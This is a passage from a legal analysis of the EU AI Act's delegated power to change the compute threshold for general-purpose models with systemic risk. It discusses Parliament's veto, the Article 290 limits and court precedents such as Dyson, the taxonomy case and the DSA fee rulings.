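A July 2022 vote illustrates how much support Parliament needs to block a delegated act. Members voted on whether to object to an act that classified some gas and nuclear activities as sustainable investments. The two responsible committees had backed the objection, which needed 353 votes at the time, as EU Law Live reported. HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)* (2022) records 278 votes in favour, 328 against and 33 abstentions, so the objection would also have failed under a simple majority. However, 320 votes, more than half of the 639 members who took part, would still have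 been 33 too few.

The veto is also limited because Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but can't amend it. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 and Parliament preferred 10^26, Parliament could only accept 10^27 or keep 10^25. Parliament and the Council also can't use a veto to make the Commission update an outdated threshold. Revoking the power would leave the threshold at its current level. To set a different threshold themselves, they would need to pass a new law, which the Commission would normally have to propose first.

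These controls are a reasonable answer to the complaint that unelected officials decide who faces the stricter rules. But the essential elements of a law cannot be delegated to the Commission, even if its decisions are subject to a veto.

Parliament and the Council can veto the Commission's changes to the criteria in Annex XIII, but not its use of those criteria to place a particular model in the tier. If Parliament blocked a lower threshold, the Commission could try to designate some of the same models one at a time.

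The courts are the main check on designation. Novelli and colleagues expect providers of designated models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations to contest the Commission's decisions, possibly as far as the Court of Justice. They see this as a useful counterweight, but also as a way for rich companies to delay the stricter duties. These challenges would do little to help Parliament if it thought the Commission was designating too few models.

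### A power without a formula

The Digital Services Act contains a much tighter delegation. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Under Article 33(2), reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the Commission must adjust this number when the Union's population has changed by at least 5% since 2020 or since the last adjustment. The new number must equal 10% of the population, rounded to the nearest million or so, which leaves the Commission almost nothing to decide. The Union had about 447 million people in 2020, so an increase to 470 million would raise the threshold to 47 million.

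Article 51(3) of the AI Act sets no numerical trigger for changing the threshold and doesn't determine the new figure. The legislature could have included a formula. Heim and Koessler mention one that would set the threshold at one-tenth of the computation used for the largest model. If that model had used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26.

But a formula would work less well here than it does for population, which is an official statistic. Heim and Koessler noted that, as of July 2024, only one model available in the EU had officially been reported as exceeding 10^25 operations, while figures for others were estimates. If the formula were based on the largest model, one company could also raise the threshold for all its competitors with a single huge training run. Heim and Koessler think regulators would still need to revise an automatic threshold as they learned more about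 which models are risky.

Article 290 requires a delegation's objectives, content, scope and duration to be explicitly defined, but it doesn't require a formula. On the narrow reading, Article 51(3) probably satisfies Article 290, because its aim, content and duration are clear and the threshold must remain a plausible proxy for high-impact capabilities.

Scope is still the weakest of the four. Article 51(3) doesn't limit how far the Commission can move a threshold, and the Commission doesn't have to show how it derived the new figure from data on current models. Parliament and the Council could have added both a limit and a duty to explain without prescribing a formula.

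## What court rulings and the Commission's record show

No EU court has ruled on Article 51(3), so the best evidence comes from disputes about other powers delegated to the Commission. The most useful ones concern the testing of vacuum cleaners, the place of nuclear power in sustainable finance, and the fees that large online platforms pay. The rulings in the last two came in September 2025 and were both appealed, so some or all of their reasoning may be overturned.

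### Measuring methods and essential elements

A 2010 directive on energy labels let the Commission settle the details for each type of product by delegated act. The label had to inform buyers about energy consumption "during use". In 2013 the Commission adopted vacuum cleaner rules that relied on tests with an empty dust receptacle. Dyson, which sells bagless cleaners, asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the rules. It argued that an empty machine doesn't perform like one in normal use, so the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the directive.

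The General Court dismissed Dyson's case in 2015. It treated the Commission's choice of test as a complex technical assessment, which it would overturn only for a manifest error. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this approach on appeal in *Dyson Ltd v European Commission* (2017). A court must first decide whether the Commission stayed within its delegated power. This is a separate legal question from how well the Commission used its discretion, and a different standard of review applies.

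The Court then found that informing consumers about efficiency during use was the directive's essential objective and reflected a political choice by the legislature. The Commission therefore had to adopt a test as close as possible to actual conditions, with some dust in the receptacle, as long as the results were scientifically valid. Because the parties disagreed about whether such tests were reproducible, the Court sent the case back to the General Court. A year later, that court annulled the whole regulation because the test method could not be separated from the rest (press release, *General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling of vacuum cleaners*, 2018).

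*Dyson* weakens the idea that a power over measurement is harmless because it is technical. But the Court did not object to the delegation itself, and the courts annulled the Commission's rules but not the directive.

The AI Act's closest equivalent to "during use" is the comparison with the most advanced models. If the Commission adopted a benchmark that tests models without tools, even though developers sell them as agents that browse the web and run code, the scores could miss much of what the models can do, like a test on an empty vacuum cleaner. The objection would be weaker than Dyson's, because Article 51 requires only "appropriate" technical tools, not tests under real conditions. An objection to using computation as a proxy would be weaker still, because Parliament and the Council chose that proxy themselves. A new computation threshold far above or below what the leading models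 use would be easier to challenge.

*Austria v Commission* (T-625/22), which the General Court decided on 10 September 2025, is much more favourable to the Commission. The EU's Taxonomy Regulation of 2020 sets criteria for calling an economic activity environmentally sustainable and leaves the technical conditions to delegated acts. In 2022 the Commission used this power to include some nuclear and gas activities, in the act that Parliament failed to block that July. Austria argued that such a political and controversial decision belonged to the legislature. Luxembourg supported Austria and nine other member states supported the Commission, according to the court's press release, *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025).

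The General Court dismissed the action. According to the case-law digest of the Court of Justice of the European Union for August and September 2025, the General Court found that the essential elements of the Taxonomy Regulation include the environmental objectives, the sustainability criteria and the requirements that the technical conditions must meet. Deciding which activities qualify is not an essential element, apart from the exclusion of solid fossil fuels, which the legislature made itself. The court reasoned that a law that had to list every technology would soon be obsolete. It also rejected the argument about controversy, because Article 290 TFEU reserves the essential elements of an area for legislation, "and not the political and controversial elements thereof".

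This ruling considerably strengthens the defence of Article 51(3). Parliament and the Council defined high-impact capabilities, and the Commission adjusts the technical condition for presuming them. Lobbying over which companies the 10^25 threshold would cover doesn't make the figure an essential element. The ruling also counts against Palumbo's suggestion that a choice may be political because it settles a disputed question.

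The taxonomy ruling is a limited guide to the Commission's powers over general-purpose AI for two reasons. The Taxonomy Regulation sets detailed requirements for the Commission's technical conditions, whereas Article 51(3) of the AI Act mostly refers to the state of the art. And a sustainable label mainly helps a company attract investment, while a place in the systemic-risk tier brings duties and possible fines. EREF (2025), a federation of renewable energy producers, complained that the ruling gives the Commission "broad leeway" to adopt politically sensitive measures. Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling* (2025) reported in November that Austria had appealed.

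The ruling also partly supplies the duty to explain that Article 51(3) lacks. The General Court said it would not replace the Commission's complex assessments with its own, but it does check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. The Commission would have trouble passing that review if it moved the compute threshold without data on current models.

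### The legal form of a general method

On the same day as the Austrian ruling, the General Court annulled the decisions that set the 2023 supervisory fees for TikTok and for Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms pay for their own supervision, in proportion to their average monthly users. The Act requires the Commission to set out the "detailed methodology" for the fees in a delegated act. The Commission had adopted a delegated act, but its provisions on counting users did no more than list three possible sources of information. The method itself, which used data from the analytics firms SensorTower and Similarweb, appeared in an annex to each company's fee decision.

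In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union did not object to a common method and held that the Commission could reasonably doubt whether the platforms' own figures were comparable. But it ruled that the annex setting out the method belonged in a delegated act, because it was a general document meant to apply to every provider. By attaching the annex to individual decisions, the Commission had avoided consulting national experts and giving Parliament and the Council a chance to object. The Commission argued that it might have to update a detailed method every year. The court was not persuaded, partly because the Digital Services Act itself gives market and technical change as a reason for using delegated acts.

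The court called the counting method an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, meaning that nobody can calculate the fee without it. It did not mean "essential" in the sense of Article 290, because then the Commission could not have adopted the method by delegated act either.

The fees stayed in effect temporarily because repaying them would have left the Commission short of money for supervision. The court gave the Commission up to 12 months from the day the judgments become final to correct the problem. De la Vega (2025), in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*, notes that the Commission could do so by amending the existing delegated act. Both judgments were under appeal and nine more fee cases were pending at the end of March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*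 (2026).

The AI Act offers several ways to set general criteria without a delegated act. The most important so far has been the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. RTR explains that such guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, though the Commission often commits itself to following them.

ESM3, a model that designs proteins, shows how much the Commission's guidelines can decide. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reported using about 10^24 operations to train it, a tenth of the compute threshold for systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. ESM3's training took about ten times that amount, but the model generates proteins, so it would normally fall outside Chapter V, even though help with biological attacks is a standard example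 of systemic risk.

The Commission could not bring ESM3 into the systemic-risk tier just by lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 or by designating the model, because both routes are open only to general-purpose models. Article 3 defines those models, and no delegated act can change that definition. The Commission could rewrite its guidelines to cover protein models, and Parliament and the Council would have no veto. If it then designated ESM3, the developer could ask a court whether a model confined to proteins really performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and the court would interpret Article 3 for itself.

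The fee rulings are a bigger threat to the part of the guidelines that explains how to estimate training computation, for example from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Article 53(5) provides for delegated acts on calculation methods for technical documentation, which includes a model's training computation. Using guidelines to set out how to count operations therefore looks somewhat similar to using an annex to set out how to count users. But the Digital Services Act obliges the Commission to adopt the fee method by delegated act, whereas Article 53(5) only empowers it to act. A provider can also depart from guidelines. The similarity would be harder to dismiss if the Commission fined a company for failing to notify a model, and the only evidence that the model had passed 10^25 operations came from the Commission's own formula.

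Martin Ebers objected in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the third draft of the code of practice required outside evaluators to assess the riskiest models before release, which the AI Act does not require. An implementing act approving that draft would have added to the law, which Article 291 TFEU doesn't allow. The July 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve codes, but the same limit would apply to any common rules it adopted under Article 56(9) if there were no adequate code.

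A series of designations comes closest to the facts of the fee cases. If the Commission designated five models and attached the same annex to each decision, with a minimum benchmark score and a formula for weighing capability against user numbers, the annex would in effect be a general rule. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" use delegated acts to supplement benchmarks and indicators, which is closer to the mandatory wording on fees than Article 53(5) is. The Commission could avoid this problem by explaining in each decision how the model meets the criteria in Annex XIII. After enough decisions, however, consistent reasoning may be hard to distinguish from a general method.

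### A duty to update the threshold

The word "shall" in Article 51(3) raises the question of whether anyone could force the Commission to change the threshold. The closest precedent is *Parliament v Commission* (C-137/21, 2023), on visa reciprocity. The United States required visas from citizens of some member states, including Bulgaria and Romania, while Americans could visit the EU without one. Under EU law, if such a situation lasted 24 months after formal notification, the Commission "shall adopt" a delegated act suspending the visa exemption for a year. The Commission did not adopt one, and Parliament sued.

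The Court of Justice dismissed the action. The same law required the Commission to consider the results of earlier efforts and the consequences for the EU's external relations. The Court concluded that the Commission had discretion over whether to suspend the exemption.

A case about the compute threshold would probably be harder to win than one about the visa law. The visa law set a fixed deadline, whereas Article 51(3) requires action only "when necessary", and the Commission makes the initial judgement of what is necessary. The AI Act is stricter in one respect, because it gives the Commission a single aim and no diplomatic considerations to balance against it. If the threshold became plainly useless as a sign of advanced capability, a court might find that the Commission no longer had discretion to leave it unchanged, but a few years of gradually declining accuracy would hardly be enough.

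As of June 2026, the Commission had used none of the ten delegated powers in the AI Act that RTR lists. The official consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the compute threshold at 10^25. Neither source covers autumn 2026, and RTR's list leaves out designations.

In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. The top priority was the implementing act on enforcement procedure and fines. A review of the compute threshold was also a priority, though a review does not commit the Commission to changing the figure. The systemic-risk criteria and energy reporting were among the "de-prioritised" items, but it was unclear whether this ruled out adoption in 2026.

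Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. The article forecast that "tens of models" would pass the threshold in the following months. Carey counted about twenty-five above it in 2025.

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) ask the Commission's AI Office to reconsider using computation at all as a proxy for whether a model is general-purpose or poses systemic risk. They argue that fine-tuning, smaller specialised models and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) make computation a poor guide to risk. They wrote the paper for a think tank, and two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the project. The Commission can revise its rule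 of thumb of 10^23 for general-purpose models at any time, because it appears only in guidelines. Dropping the presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 would probably take a new law.

If the Commission leaves the threshold alone, the tier expands without any Commission decision. Critics of the delegation can fairly say that the timing of an update is a policy choice. But the expansion follows from a number that Parliament and the Council set, and without the delegation only a new law could correct that number.

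### Who could go to court

It is too late to challenge Article 51(3) directly. Actions for annulment have to start within about two months of publication, and for the original AI Act that period ended in 2024. The July 2026 amendments are unlikely to have reopened it, since they did not change Article 51. Larsson and colleagues thought annulment of the Act was not "too likely", and a direct action can no longer achieve it.

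A new delegated act would start a new two-month period for challenges. Parliament, the Council and any member state could challenge it without showing that it affects them, as Austria did with the taxonomy. A company would have to show that the act concerns it directly and needs no further implementing measures, or meet a stricter test of individual concern. A provider that a lower threshold brought into the tier would have a good case for meeting the first test, because the duty to notify would apply to it automatically. Winning may not bring compensation. In 2021 the General Court dismissed Dyson's damages claim over label rules the company had defeated, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment on Dyson's appeal.

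People who wanted the stricter rules to cover more models would find it much harder to sue. If the Commission raised the threshold, the companies freed from those rules would have no reason to challenge it, and an individual or campaign group could rarely show direct concern. In the taxonomy disputes, environmental groups got to the General Court by first requesting an internal review from the Commission under special rules on environmental law. The AI Act has no equivalent, so a challenge to a higher threshold would depend on Parliament, the Council or a government.

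Forcing the Commission to act is harder still for a company. Parliament, the Council or a member state could call on the Commission to update the threshold and sue if it failed to respond within two months. A company can bring such a case only over an act that the Commission should have addressed to it, which rules out a general threshold.

A provider that receives a designation or a fine can challenge that decision and, in the same case, argue that the general rule behind it is unlawful. This argument is called a plea of illegality, and it has no separate deadline. If it succeeds, the court disregards the rule in that case without annulling it. The fashion retailer Zalando made this plea when it challenged its designation as a very large platform, arguing that the threshold of 45 million users did not account for the nature of a platform or its actual risks. The General Court rejected the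 plea in September 2025, partly because a qualitative assessment of each platform would be slow and expensive. A provider that challenged the 10^25 compute threshold as too crude would probably get a similar answer.

A plea of illegality only helps if the contested decision depends on the rule being challenged. A provider fined under the original threshold, adopted by Parliament and the Council, gains nothing by proving that the Commission had no right to change it. Nor can a provider challenge the delegation by contesting a designation made under the original Annex XIII. A court is therefore unlikely to decide whether Article 51(3) complies with Article 290 until the Commission has used the power it grants.
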